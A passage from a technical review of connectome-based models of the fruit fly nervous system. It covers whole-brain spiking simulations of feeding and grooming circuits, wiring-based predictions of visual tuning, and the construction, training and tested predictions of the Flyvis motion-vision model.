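Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons in them fire. Shiu and colleagues tested the model independently on this circuit, which shares no part with the feeding circuit. Activating 147 of these touch neurons in the model activated all the cell types that earlier experiments had linked to grooming. Only four neurons could then drive aDN1, one of the neurons that command grooming, and two of those had effects of less than 2 spikes per second.

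The model also made a more difficult prediction about two groups of touch neurons, JO-CE and JO-F. It predicted that only JO-CE would strongly excite aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming, even though both groups connect directly to it, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. Calcium imaging in live flies confirmed this. In the simulation, the difference comes from three neurons, probably inhibitory, that receive input from JO-F and connect to aBN1. When the researchers silenced all three in the model, JO-F could activate aBN1. They have not tested this explanation in flies, but it illustrates how a simulation adds to a list of connections by computing the combined effect of direct and indirect routes.

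The results also do not depend heavily on the value of the free parameter. When the researchers raised or lowered $W_{\text{syn}}$ by 30%, adjusting the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell from 91% to 88% and 85%. Making inhibition 50% weaker or stronger relative to excitation gave 88% and 89%. The signs of the connections matter more. If glutamate excites instead of inhibiting, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppress MN9, and the false positive rate in the screen rises from 1% to 16%. The model's most surprising success therefore depends on the rule that glutamate inhibits, which comes from physiology rather than the map.

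### What a silent baseline excludes

Real neurons often fire without any particular stimulus, but in the model the baseline rate is zero. Inhibiting a silent neuron lowers its voltage but doesn't change its output, so inhibition affects the rest of the network only when something else is exciting the target. Bitter neurons could suppress MN9 in the simulations because the researchers activated sugar neurons at the same time.

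Activating a cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory and connects strongly to Scapula, another inhibitory type, which connects to Roundup, an important input to the motor neuron MN9. Shiu and colleagues suggest that in a real fly, Phantom inhibits Scapula, which allows Roundup to fire, an effect called disinhibition. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing, which probably explains the error.

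A model whose neurons are silent at baseline cannot represent a signal that consists of a drop in activity. Vision starts with such a signal: when light increases, the voltage of L1 and L2 drops. If these cells start at rest and transmit only when they spike, lowering their voltage changes nothing downstream, and in a simulation that began at the photoreceptors, the signal would not get past the first synapse.

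The model also fails to predict the effects of a cell type called Usnea, for a different reason. Silencing Usnea makes flies less responsive to sugar, and activating it triggers proboscis extension. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, which the map doesn't show. When they reduced the activity of a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This result supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it.

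### Inferring what a cell sees from its inputs

Seung used the same map, without a simulation, to predict what shape of stimulus would best excite a cell based on where its inputs lie in the visual field. His main example is Dm3, a set of three cell types in the medulla whose responses physiologists had never recorded.

The strongest input to Dm3 comes from Tm1 cells, which respond to darkening and occur once per facet of the eye. For each Dm3 cell, Seung mapped its Tm1 inputs and their synapse counts on a hexagonal grid. The inputs formed a narrow strip, typically about four times as long as it was wide. Each of the three Dm3 types had strips along a different axis of the grid. A dark bar along the strip will excite all of these Tm1 cells at once, while a bar across it will excite few. Seung therefore predicted that Dm3 cells, if they simply add up their Tm1 inputs, respond best to edges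 or bars at one particular orientation. He made the same prediction for three related types, TmY4 and two kinds of TmY9, and proposed that the six types form a circuit for seeing shapes.

The connections between these cells fit that idea. Dm3 cells mostly connect to cells with a roughly perpendicular orientation. Dm3 is probably inhibitory, so this would sharpen each cell's preference. TmY cells, which are probably excitatory, mostly connect to others of their own type, which could help them fill in a faint or broken contour. Neuroscientists proposed both arrangements for the mammalian visual cortex decades ago.

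Some of Seung's predictions depend on quantities that the wiring doesn't provide, such as a cell's threshold. LC10e, a cell type that carries signals out of the optic lobe, receives input from both kinds of TmY9, whose preferred orientations are perpendicular and which are slightly offset from each other in the visual field. If LC10e's threshold is high enough that it needs both inputs at once, it could detect corners. If one input is enough, it would respond to an edge at either orientation. Seung also warned that longer excitatory routes might make a cell respond to a larger region of the visual field than its direct inputs suggest.

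*Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (2025) measured the visual responses of 43 fly cell types and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for orientation tuning but surprisingly poor for receptive field size, the extent of the area a cell responds to. This supports the kind of inference Seung made about orientation and suggests that his worry about longer routes was justified.

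The support for Seung's six cell types in particular is weaker. According to Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, physiologists had directly observed orientation tuning only in T4 and T5 cells. They fed simulated dark bars into the L1, L2 and L3 cells of a whole-brain model like that of Shiu and colleagues, and found orientation tuning in Dm3 and TmY cells. Across the cells they analysed, the preferred orientation in the simulation differed from the one suggested by the cell's input map by 13.7 degrees on average, compared with 45 degrees expected by chance. But both methods start from the same wiring, so their agreement shows that adding spikes and indirect connections does not overturn Seung's reading, not how real Dm3 cells respond.

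This kind of inference has had some direct success elsewhere in the fly's visual system. Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, traced the pathway from the eye to the fly's head compass and found that one class of relay cells, TuBu08, collects input from a particular horizontal position in the visual field, regardless of height. That could explain why vertical stripes influence the compass so strongly, an effect physiologists already knew about. They also used the wiring to infer which features and which parts of the visual field reach each neuron that feeds the compass, and confirmed some of these inferences with recordings.

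### The connectome as a starting estimate

In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) want to measure the "effectome", a table of how strongly each neuron affects each other neuron in a living fly. They want to use the connectome to make this measurement practical, rather than treat synapse counts as the final measure of those effects.

Recording two neurons is not enough to learn whether one affects the other, because a third may drive both. Suppose that neuron X has no effect on neuron Y, but both receive the same fluctuating signal Z. Their activity will be correlated, and if X also receives an independent signal of the same size as Z, a standard regression would estimate the effect of X on Y at 0.5 instead of zero. Pospisil and colleagues borrow a technique from statistics called instrumental variables. They propose making X sensitive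 to light and stimulating it with a randomly varying laser L, so that L influences Y only through X. The effect of X on Y is then

$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(L, Y)}{\operatorname{cov}(L, X)}$$

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two signals vary together. In the example, the laser has no relation to Y, so the estimate is zero, as it should be. The method assumes that effects are linear, meaning that doubling the activity of X doubles its effect on Y.

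Applying this to a whole brain would take an impractical amount of data because there are about ten billion ordered pairs of neurons. But only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior (an initial guess with a stated uncertainty) and revises it as data arrive. For each pair, the guess is proportional to the signed synapse count. The uncertainty is small for pairs without synapses and larger for connected pairs. It is never zero, so enough data can correct a wrong guess, such as one caused by a synapse missing from the connectome.

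In simulations with 121,327 neurons, using the connectome as a prior cut the amount of data needed by at least a factor of ten. That gain depends on how well the connectome's weights match the true effects. Pospisil and colleagues generated the "true" effects by adding errors to those same weights, so the two roughly matched by construction. The match could be much worse in a living fly, as the roundworm experiments suggest, and the method would then need more data to reach the same accuracy. They proposed the experiment but did not carry it out in flies.

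They also used the map to decide which neurons to measure first. Their linear model computes activity at each time step by multiplying the previous step's activity by the weight matrix. Some patterns of activity, the matrix's eigenvectors, keep their shape and only grow, shrink or oscillate. The patterns with the largest effects involved fairly small groups of neurons, so researchers could feasibly stimulate and record them together. One of these groups matched a circuit that researchers had already proposed for comparing motion in opposite directions. But the thousandth pattern was still about a tenth as strong as the first, so measuring a handful of circuits would not explain the activity of the whole brain.

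### Walking in the nerve cord

Walking is a harder test for synapse counts, because the circuit has to generate a rhythm that its input does not contain. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the fly's nerve cord by Pugliese and colleagues (2025), with synapse counts as weights and a constant drive to DNg100, a pair of neurons that descend from the brain and initiate forward walking. The leg motor neurons became rhythmically active, and within each leg, those that swing it forward were consistently out of step with those that pull it back. By removing neurons from the model, Pugliese and colleagues identified a circuit of three neurons that was necessary and sufficient for the rhythm in four connectome datasets.

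In a September 2026 preprint, Guan and colleagues asked whether these results depend on the fly's specific wiring. They built simplified models of the leg circuits from two male nerve cords, each with about 10,000 neurons. All neurons had the same properties, and the models had only three parameters, each applied to the whole network: the overall strength of connections, the relative strength of inhibition, and the drive to DNg100. They then rewired each network in six ways that preserved progressively more of its structure. The loosest kept only the number of connections. Stricter ones kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, or the number of connections between groups of neurons with the same developmental origin. They tested every network with the same 132 settings, so the real wiring had no advantage in tuning.

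In one nerve cord, 19 of 40 rewired networks could produce a more regular rhythm than the real network, and in the other, 8 of 30 could. A model's ability to oscillate is therefore weak evidence that its wiring is right.

The real wiring coordinated opposing muscles better than the rewired networks did. Guan and colleagues paired the motor neurons that extend each joint with those that flex it, and scored how well the two groups alternated. Perfect alternation scores 1, groups that are active together score below zero, and pairs that are barely active count as zero. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired networks scored 0.15 and 0.08. None of the scores is high, partly because many of the 20 pairs were hardly active. Most of the real wiring's advantage came from the joint where the leg meets the body.

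The likely reason is an arrangement the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago, in which neurons that excite one muscle inhibit its opponent. Both real networks had this pattern overall, and none of the rewired ones did. Guan and colleagues then swapped connections between opposing groups of motor neurons, while keeping each motor neuron's total excitation and inhibition nearly the same. Coordination disappeared, although the rhythm continued. Swapping connections within a group left most of the coordination in place. The effect in the second nerve cord went in the same direction but did not meet every criterion they had set in advance.

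These results come from models without a body or feedback from the legs, and Guan and colleagues have not compared them with recordings from walking flies. They also depend on the same assumption about glutamate as the feeding predictions. In earlier, shorter simulations, treating glutamate as excitatory removed the real wiring's advantage over networks rewired within developmental groups.

### Where synapse counts succeed and fail

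The model of Shiu and colleagues works best when specific sensory neurons drive a specific response through a few steps, and when the question is whether a neuron becomes active or which of two inputs wins. Feeding and grooming both fit this description. Shiu and colleagues compare conditions across a range of input strengths because they do not trust the absolute firing rates. They note that a similar model reproduced the activity of the fly's head compass, which relies on loops between neurons, so the method may also be able to handle such loops.

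The model does not include the fly's internal state. Hunger changes how strongly sugar neurons respond, and thirst does the same for water neurons. Researchers choose the firing rates of these neurons in the simulation, so they can represent a hungry or full fly by changing the inputs. But the model cannot represent a neuromodulator that changes the strength of connections deeper in the circuit.

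The model also handles timing poorly, especially in vision. Every neuron has the same time constant, so one signal can lag behind another mainly by passing through more neurons or taking longer to reach a threshold. When Liew and colleagues stimulated their spiking model with bars, most of the motion-sensitive T4 and T5 cells stayed almost silent. The researchers attribute this to the bars being stationary. Part of the pathway to these cells works by releasing neurons from inhibition, so the model's lack of baseline firing may also contribute.

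A model can avoid the baseline problem without spikes. In *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses*, Xie, Ren and colleagues (2025) added up the signed influence of the lamina cells on every other neuron over many routes through the same map. Because these sums can be negative, an inhibited neuron can still pass on a signal. The predicted responses to brightening and darkening had an average correlation of 0.84 with 22 sets of recordings, and the model's T4 and T5 cells preferred the expected directions. However, they applied a filter and a nonlinear function to the output to match it to biological recordings, so part of the agreement comes from outside the wiring.

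## How the model of fly motion vision is built from wiring and trained on a task

The whole-brain simulations simulate motion vision poorly because their neurons share one time constant and stay silent until something excites them. Flyvis, Lappalainen and colleagues' 2024 model, covers only the motion pathways of one optic lobe, but it allows each cell type its own time constant and resting potential. The researchers found these values by task optimization, which here meant training the simulated circuit to detect motion, a job they think the real circuit does. *Flyvis Documentation*, from co-author Srinivas Turaga's lab, provides the code, the trained models and tutorials.

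### Joining partial maps into one repeated pattern

Most of the wiring in Flyvis comes from two reconstructions of optic-lobe tissue made at the Janelia Research Campus. Both are older than the 2024 whole-brain map, which Flyvis does not use. One, FIB-25, covers seven columns of the medulla. The other, FIB-19, covers the whole optic lobe and has detailed wiring for the inputs to T4 and T5. The researchers had 1,801 neurons from the two datasets.

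For each pair of cell types, the model needs the average number of synapses at each relative position, such as how many a Mi9 cell makes onto a T4d cell in its own column and how many onto one a column away. That requires knowing which column each neuron belongs to, and people had worked this out by hand for only about 830 neurons, none of them T5 cells. An algorithm placed the others by alternating between estimating the typical synapse counts between types from the neurons already in place and putting each remaining neuron where its connections best matched those estimates. Lappalainen and colleagues report in their supplement that the algorithm put 87% of the 830 neurons in the right column when it had all the hand annotations, and 64% when it had only a tenth of them.

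Where the two datasets overlapped, the team used the larger estimate for each connection. They then deleted connections that averaged less than one synapse. Half of the remaining connections average fewer than 1.6 synapses, far below the whole-brain map's threshold of five. Averaging over several columns gives some protection against chance errors, unlike using a single count.

The researchers built some parts of the model by hand. Neither dataset includes the lamina or its connections from the photoreceptors, so they reused an earlier model of these based on published anatomy. They also corrected the inputs to T5 cells, because the reconstruction did not fully capture the sideways offset that an earlier anatomical study had found in the connections from Tm9 cells. They replaced those connections with a bell-shaped distribution centred on the column given in that study. This correction is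 based on anatomy, not recordings of activity, and it matters because a direction-selective cell needs inputs from more than one place.

The finished pattern repeats over a hexagonal grid of 721 columns, about as many as a real eye has facets. It has 64 cell types, but the model has 65 because it splits the giant CT1 cell into two types, one in the medulla and one in the lobula, each with a separate unit in every column. Sixty-three types occur once per column, and the other two, Lawf1 and Lawf2, have 123 cells each. That makes 45,669 neurons with 1,513,231 connections. The paper's methods section calls these connections synapses, but they must be pairs of connected neurons, because repeating the pattern's 2,355 entries 721 times gives about 1.7 million pairs, some of which would run off the edge of the grid.

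Flyvis leaves out most of the cells that spread over many columns, including the Dm and Pm families, because the datasets contain only fragments of them. The Dm3 cells that Seung proposed as orientation detectors are therefore missing from the model.

### The two equations

The voltage equation is the one for a simulated neuron at the start of this report, except that neurons of the same type now share their physical properties:

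$$\tau_{t_i} \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, f(V_j) + V^{\text{rest}}_{t_i} + e_i$$

All neurons of cell type $t_i$ have the same time constant $\tau_{t_i}$ and resting potential $V^{\text{rest}}_{t_i}$. As before, $V$ is voltage, $e_i$ is the light input and $f$ sets negative voltages to zero. The second equation gives the weight of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$:

$$w_{ij} = \alpha_{t_i t_j}\, \sigma_{t_i t_j}\, N_{t_i t_j \Delta u \Delta v}$$

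The sign $\sigma_{t_i t_j}$ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition. The synapse count $N$ depends on the two cell types and on the offset between the two neurons' columns, which $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ measure along two axes of the grid. The non-negative scale factor $\alpha_{t_i t_j}$ is the strength of one synapse from type $t_j$ onto type $t_i$. Training sets its value and leaves the signs and counts fixed.

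Suppose training has set the strength of a synapse from Mi1 onto T4 at 0.02. Five synapses from one Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell then have a total weight of 0.1, and ten from another have a total weight of 0.2. If both Mi1 cells are at voltage 2, they contribute 0.2 and 0.4. Training can raise or lower both contributions, but the second will always be twice the first. Tm3 cells also excite T4, but training sets the strength of their synapses separately. If it is 0.05, five Tm3 synapses have a total weight of 0.25, more than ten from Mi1. Shiu and colleagues, by contrast, used one synaptic strength for the whole brain, so in their model ten synapses always outweigh five.

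Synapse counts therefore fix only the spatial shape of a connection in Flyvis, and training sets its strength. If every count from Mi1 to T4 were twice as large, halving the scale factor would give exactly the same network, so only the ratios between counts at different offsets matter. If two cell types connect at only one offset, the count has no effect on what the model can do.

The function $f$ has no adjustable parameters because they would be redundant. The researchers explain in the published *Peer Review File* that making $f$ steeper is equivalent to raising the scale factors, and that shifting its threshold is equivalent to changing the resting potentials.

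### From two billion unknowns to 734

Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many parameters they would have had to fit under weaker assumptions. Each row of the table adds one assumption to those above it. $T$ is the number of cell types (65) and $C$ is the number of columns (721). For simplicity, every type is treated as present in every column.

| Assumption | Formula | Unknown parameters |
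|---|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other, and each has its own properties | $(TC)^2 + 2TC$ | 2,196,421,955 |
| The same pattern repeats in every column, and cells of a type share their properties | $T^2C + 2T$ | 3,046,355 |
| Neurons connect only within five columns of each other ($P$ = 91 positions) | $T^2P + 2T$ | 384,605 |
| Only $Q$ = 604 pairs of cell types connect | $QP + 2T$ | 55,094 |
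| Synapse counts fix the shape of each connection | $Q + 2T$ | 734 |

The paper gives 55,185 in the fourth row, which is the formula's result for 605 pairs of types instead of 604. This discrepancy does not affect the last row, which consists of 65 time constants, 65 resting potentials and 604 scale factors.

The largest reduction, by a factor of 721, comes from assuming that the columns are identical. The measured wiring accounts for the last two rows, which together reduce the number by a factor of about 520, mostly because of the synapse counts.

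Most brain regions have no repeating columns, but cell types alone can still greatly reduce the number of parameters a model needs. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers estimate that a model of the whole fly brain with unconstrained wiring would need about 17 billion connection strengths. Using the connectome and giving neurons of the same type the same properties would reduce this to about 38,800 parameters.

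### Training on film clips

The task is to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which the pattern of light moves at each point in an image. Optic flow is hard to measure in ordinary film, but a computer-animated film can come with the true values. Lappalainen and colleagues used 23 sequences from one such film, *Sintel*. They converted each frame to greyscale and averaged the brightness around 721 points, one for each column. All eight types of photoreceptor in a column receive the same value, so the model has no colour vision.

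Twenty-three sequences are few for training. According to Turaga Lab's *Optic flow task*, a tutorial for the released code, the researchers cropped each sequence into three side-by-side views, which gave 69. During training, the software also flips and rotates the clips at random, changes their contrast and brightness, and adds noise. Without these variations, the model might depend on chance patterns in the film, such as a direction in which things often move. Each training example lasts 19 frames, or 792 milliseconds.

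The simulation advances in steps of 20 milliseconds. At each step, a neuron's voltage moves toward the level its current input would eventually produce. The fraction of the distance it covers is the step length divided by the time constant, which is 40% for a time constant of 50 milliseconds and 100% for 20 milliseconds. With a shorter time constant the voltage would overshoot, so the researchers treated any shorter time constant as 20 milliseconds. According to the tutorial, fly neurons can respond to changes as fast as 5 to 20 milliseconds, so training cannot represent the fastest responses accurately. The team accepted this to save computing time and memory, and reports that shorter steps brought no qualitative improvement in performance or in the predictions.

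A second network, the decoder, translates the circuit's activity into optic flow. At each step it receives the current voltages of 34 cell types in the medulla and beyond, with negative values set to zero. It combines signals from neighbouring columns to produce a direction and speed for each column. The decoder has 7,427 parameters, ten times as many as the circuit.

Despite its many parameters, the decoder cannot do the task by itself, because it has no memory and a single moment of brightness contains no motion. Any information about the past has to come from the dynamics of the circuit. The decoder could still, in principle, do part of the motion detection by comparing a slow cell in one column with a fast cell in the next. When a referee asked about this, the researchers replaced the activity of one cell type at a time with its average. The error rose most for T4 cells, which suggests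 that the trained decoders rely mainly on signals that are already direction-selective.

Training uses backpropagation through time. The software runs a clip forward through about 40 steps and measures the error in the decoder's output. It then works backward through the same steps, using the chain rule to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. A scale factor acts in every column and at every step, so the calculation adds up its effects over all of them. The software then changes all the parameters of the circuit and decoder slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next four clips. The models could estimate flow in new clips after about 250,000 of these updates.

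All time constants start at 50 milliseconds, and the resting potentials start at random values around 0.5. The scale factors start at values that give every pair of connected types the same average weight, 0.01. A pair with many synapses therefore starts no stronger on average than a pair with few, so any difference in average strength has to come from training.

A neuron whose voltage stays below zero passes nothing on, so its incoming connections have no effect on the error in the backward calculation. Such a neuron could stay silent throughout training. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for 150,000 updates that adjusts the resting potentials so that each cell type has an average voltage near 5 units during the film clips. The penalty is a hundred times stronger for voltages that are too low than for voltages that are too high.

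The team trained 50 models on the same wiring and task because models trained in the same way predicted different responses for the same neuron, as the dissertation *From Connectome to Computation* (2026) explains. According to the paper's methods section, all 50 started from the same parameter values. The *Peer Review File* instead describes random starting points, and adds that the models also differed in the order of the clips and in the random changes made to those clips. From each training run, the team kept the version with the lowest error on clips not used for training.

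### What Flyvis takes from outside the wiring

Flyvis was trained without any recordings of neural activity, but it depends on a good deal of information that is not in the wiring. The signs of its connections come mainly from a gene expression study by Davis and colleagues, which shows the transmitter each cell type probably releases. The modellers converted transmitters to signs by the usual rule for the fly, with exceptions where they knew which receptors the target cells have, as for the photoreceptor R8. For a few cell types without data, they guessed a plausible transmitter.

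The modellers also supplied the grouping into cell types and treated all columns as identical, which is an approximation. In the *Peer Review File*, they cite a study of seven neighbouring columns in which synapse counts varied by roughly 10%. Columns differ more across the eye, where some specialize in colour or in the polarization of light. The recordings used to test the model also mostly average over columns, so they are unlikely to reveal errors caused by this approximation.

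Physiology also shaped the equations. Like many real neurons in the early visual system, Flyvis neurons do not spike. CT1 consists of separate units because experiments had shown that its terminals work independently. An earlier version that joined parts of CT1 by electrical synapses often oscillated. The model gives every other neuron a single voltage, treats transmitter release as instantaneous, and omits electrical synapses and neuromodulators.

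The remaining input is the task, and choosing it required knowing that this part of the brain detects motion. The penalty on silent neurons adds the assumption that every cell type is active during natural scenes. One referee objected to the draft abstract's claim that measurements of connectivity alone could predict neural activity, because the models also needed knowledge of what the circuit computes. The researchers agreed and limited the claim to the activity underlying "a specified neural computation".

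## What the motion-vision model predicted, and which constraints it needed

In the work on Flyvis, a prediction is a response that the trained models produce without having been fitted to recordings of it. Most of these responses were already known. Lappalainen and colleagues showed the trained models stimuli like those physiologists had shown to flies, such as flashes and moving edges, and compared the results with 26 published studies. The comparison tests whether wiring, connection signs and a task could have replaced those recordings. It is a weaker test than forecasting an unknown result, because people who know the right answer can unintentionally make modelling choices that favour it.

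The 50 trained models differ from one another, and most published results describe either the ten with the lowest error on the optic flow task or the average of a group of similar models that did well on it. Because the models' voltages have arbitrary units, they can be compared with recordings on the direction, shape and timing of a response, but not on its size in millivolts.

### Responses to flashes and moving edges

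To find out whether a cell type prefers brightening or darkening, the researchers let each model settle on a grey screen and then showed it a bright or dark disc, six columns in radius, for one second. They summarized the central cell's response as a flash response index:

$$\text{FRI} = \frac{r_{\text{ON}} - r_{\text{OFF}}}{r_{\text{ON}} + r_{\text{OFF}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{ON}}$ is the cell's peak voltage during the bright flash plus the absolute value of its lowest voltage during either flash, and $r_{\text{OFF}}$ is its peak voltage during the dark flash plus that same absolute value. If a cell peaks at 3 during the bright flash and at 1 during the dark one, and its lowest voltage is −1, then $r_{\text{ON}}$ is 4, $r_{\text{OFF}}$ is 2 and the index is 0.33. A positive index marks an ON cell and a negative one an OFF cell.

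Physiologists had established the preference of 32 cell types, counting the two parts of CT1 separately. The median index across the ensemble had the right sign for all 32, and the single model with the lowest task error had the right sign for 30. Models with random physiological parameters also do well on this test, so they are a better baseline than coin flips, which would get all 32 right about once in four billion attempts. The ensemble also predicts the preference of the other 33 types, and Lappalainen and colleagues suggest using the agreement among models as a measure of confidence in each prediction.

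For motion, the researchers moved bright and dark edges across the model's eye in 12 directions and at six speeds, from about 14 to 145 degrees per second. They computed a direction selectivity index by treating each response as an arrow that points in the direction of motion, with a length equal to the size of the response, and adding the arrows up. The index is 0 if a cell responds equally to every direction, because the arrows cancel, and 1 if it responds to only one. They also lowered the index for cells that barely respond to the kind of edge being tested, bright or dark.

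In the model, T4 cells responded selectively to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges, as in the fly. The nine main cell types that feed them (Mi1, Tm3, Mi4, Mi9, Tm1, Tm2, Tm4, Tm9 and CT1) showed no preference for a direction, so the model correctly predicted that direction selectivity begins in T4 and T5.

The models' predictions of direction selectivity depended on more than which cells have asymmetric wiring. The researchers estimated that 19 cell types have the asymmetric inputs from several columns that direction selectivity requires, but only 12 of these were direction-selective in the models. Tm3 and Tm4 were among the seven that were not, and the amount of sideways offset in a cell's inputs predicted its selectivity poorly.

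The researchers also simulated flashes at one facet at a time to map the area to which each input cell in the model responds. Tm3 and Tm4 responded to an area two columns in radius (11.6 degrees), and the other inputs to an area one column in radius, in agreement with recordings. Of the model's results, this one probably depends most on the synapse counts, which fix the spatial shape of every connection.

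### The mechanism in T4 and T5

T4c prefers upward motion. In the models with this preference, Mi1 and Tm3 quickly excite the cell from the centre of its receptive field, while Mi4 and CT1 inhibit it, with a delay, from the upper side. A bright edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the cell depolarizes before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down reaches the upper side first, so the delayed inhibition coincides with the excitation and cancels much of it, a mechanism known as the Barlow-Levick veto. Voltage recordings from T4 cells by Gruntman and colleagues show the same combination of fast excitation and offset, delayed inhibition. This combination emerged in the models without any measured delays, and most of the difference between the two directions came from the timing of Mi4. T5 works similarly, with inhibition from CT1 and excitation from Tm9.

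In the models, T4 cells with the same preferred direction also excite one another, which strengthens their response when a large part of the scene moves together. Physiologists had largely ignored this mutual excitation.

During peer review, the researchers compared the mechanism with experiments by Strother and colleagues, who had blocked the inputs to T4 one at a time in living flies. They set the output of each input type to zero in the models. As in the flies, T4c stopped responding without Mi1, responded less without Tm3 and was unaffected by the loss of Mi9. Without Mi4, T4c still responded in both, but the response lasted longer than normal only in the models. This mismatch matters because Mi4 supplies the crucial inhibition in the models. The test used only models whose T4c cells already preferred the right direction, so it shows that those models produce this preference mostly as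 the fly does, but it gives little evidence about the other models.

Physiologists disagree about whether T4 and T5 also amplify motion in the preferred direction, and the models match the voltage recordings, which show only suppression. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* reports that, in calcium imaging, all eight T4 and T5 subtypes amplified responses to motion in the preferred direction on one side of the receptive field and suppressed responses to motion in the null direction on the other. Lappalainen and colleagues repeated Gruntman's analysis in the models, comparing the response to a moving bar with the sum of the responses to bars shown separately at each position, and found suppression but no amplification. They argue, reasonably, that voltage recordings are the fairer comparison for a model of voltage.

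### What the models get wrong

Tm4, an input to T5, hyperpolarizes in the fly when a bright flash reaches a single facet of the eye. In the group of models with the lowest task error, it depolarizes on average. The perfect score on ON and OFF preference came from a much wider flash and the median of the ensemble, so both results can be true.

A larger weakness is that the T5 cells in many models also respond to moving bright edges, which real T5 cells do not. According to the *Peer Review File*, all four T4 subtypes responded more strongly to bright edges than to dark ones, as they should, but only three of the four T5 subtypes preferred dark edges. The unwanted response became weak when the researchers kept only models with the correct flash preferences and preferred directions. But that selection uses recordings, so the improvement is not a prediction in the sense used above.

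Knowledge of the recordings also influenced which models the paper reports. An early draft described the mechanism using the single model with the lowest task error. A referee pointed out that its L1 and L2 cells responded to a flash in one phase, whereas real ones respond in two. The researchers found that other models in the ensemble had the two-phase response, and replaced the single model with an average over the best-performing group, which had it too. Averaging is a sensible way to reduce the effect of chance differences between training runs, and they chose the group by task error, not by its fit to recordings, but they made the change after seeing the mismatch.

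Training cannot fix some errors, because the model's equations cannot express the right behaviour. Each input to a model neuron adds to or subtracts from its voltage, so one input cannot change how strongly another acts on the same cell, as some real synapses can. Lappalainen and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot account for such nonlinear synapses. They also cite evidence that a fly's behavioural state alters its ON motion pathway, but the model has no variable for that state.

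### Forecasts about unrecorded cells

The prediction that drew the most attention is that TmY3, a cell type that runs from the medulla to the lobula and lobula plate, responds selectively to moving bright edges, as it often does in the best-performing models. These models show the same for TmY4 and TmY18, but those cells receive input from T4 and may inherit its preference, whereas none of TmY3's known inputs is direction-selective. If the prediction is right, the fly has a second place where it computes the direction of motion from inputs that don't signal it, in a circuit that neuroscientists have studied for more than 60 years.

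The 50 models in the ensemble differ in detail and fall into four groups. In the group with the lowest task error, TmY3 prefers front-to-back or downward motion. In another group it prefers back-to-front motion, and in the remaining two it has no preferred direction. Lappalainen and colleagues favour the first group's prediction partly because only those models also reproduce the known OFF preference of Mi9, one of TmY3's inputs. This prediction therefore depends on the connectome, the task and a recording of a different cell.

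Two referees asked for an experiment. The researchers replied that their labs were computational and could not do one, and that the comparison with 26 studies was already a demanding test. They added that unpublished work in Michael Reiser's lab hinted at motion selectivity in TmY3, but that Reiser described the whole picture as more complex. No published test of the prediction seems to exist yet.

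The closest recordings are from other cells. *Direction Selectivity of TmY Neurites in Drosophila* (Zhao, Ke and colleagues, 2023) describes a newly identified type, TmY-ds, which exchanges synapses with T4 and T5. It is therefore a poor stand-in for TmY3, which is interesting because it gets no input from T4 or T5. For TmY4, Seung drew a different inference from the whole-brain map. He suggested that horizontal background motion might suppress TmY4, because it is inhibited by wide-field lobula plate cells that T4 and T5 drive. Flyvis lacks those cells. TmY4 could respond to local motion but stay quiet when the whole scene moves, so testing either prediction would require recordings with stimuli of different sizes.

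A newer study, *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila*, reports that blocking two inhibitory cell types, C2 and C3, alters direction selectivity in T4 and T5, probably in part because C2 normally suppresses Mi1. Flyvis includes both types, but the published account of how it works focuses on Mi4, CT1 and the links between T4 cells. Silencing C2 and C3 in the released models would be a fair test, since the modellers did not have these results when they trained the models.

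The models also predict which stimulus should drive each cell most strongly. For T4c, it is a dark disc in the centre followed by a bright edge moving up, rather than the bright edge alone. For T5c, it is a bright disc followed by a dark edge moving up. Physiologists have recorded from T4 and T5 many times, so these cells are easier to record than TmY3, and a laboratory could test the prediction with existing methods.

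### Removing one constraint at a time

Referee 2 remarked that models with random parameters already reproduced the flash responses, and asked how much each component contributed. Lappalainen and colleagues responded by testing versions of the model that each lacked one or more constraints. They trained 50 models of each version and compared the ten with the lowest task error. If a version lacked a measurement, the missing values were learned in training. In the version with random parameters, they trained only the decoder.

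The table gives the results for the three main predictions. "Yes" means Lappalainen and colleagues judged the prediction accurate. The underlying measures are correlations, which vary in strength.

| Version of the model | ON or OFF preference | Direction selectivity | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints: connections between cells, synapse counts, signs and task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
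| Same wiring and signs, random physiological parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Synapse counts unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signs unknown | No | Yes | No |
| Signs and counts unknown | No | Yes | No |
| Connections known only between cell types, signs known | Yes | No | No |
| Connections known only between cell types, signs unknown | No | No | No |
| T4 subtypes merged into one type, and T5 subtypes into another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
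| All cell types merged into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed | Like random parameters | Like random parameters | Like random parameters |
| Trained to reproduce its own input instead of estimating motion | Like random parameters | Like random parameters | Like random parameters |

Whether a cell prefers ON or OFF depends on the signs of the synapses leading to it, because each inhibitory step after the photoreceptors reverses the preference, almost regardless of how strong or fast the synapses are. Real cells receive signals by several routes, so synapse strengths can matter when those routes conflict, but the success of the random models suggests that this seldom changes a cell's preference.

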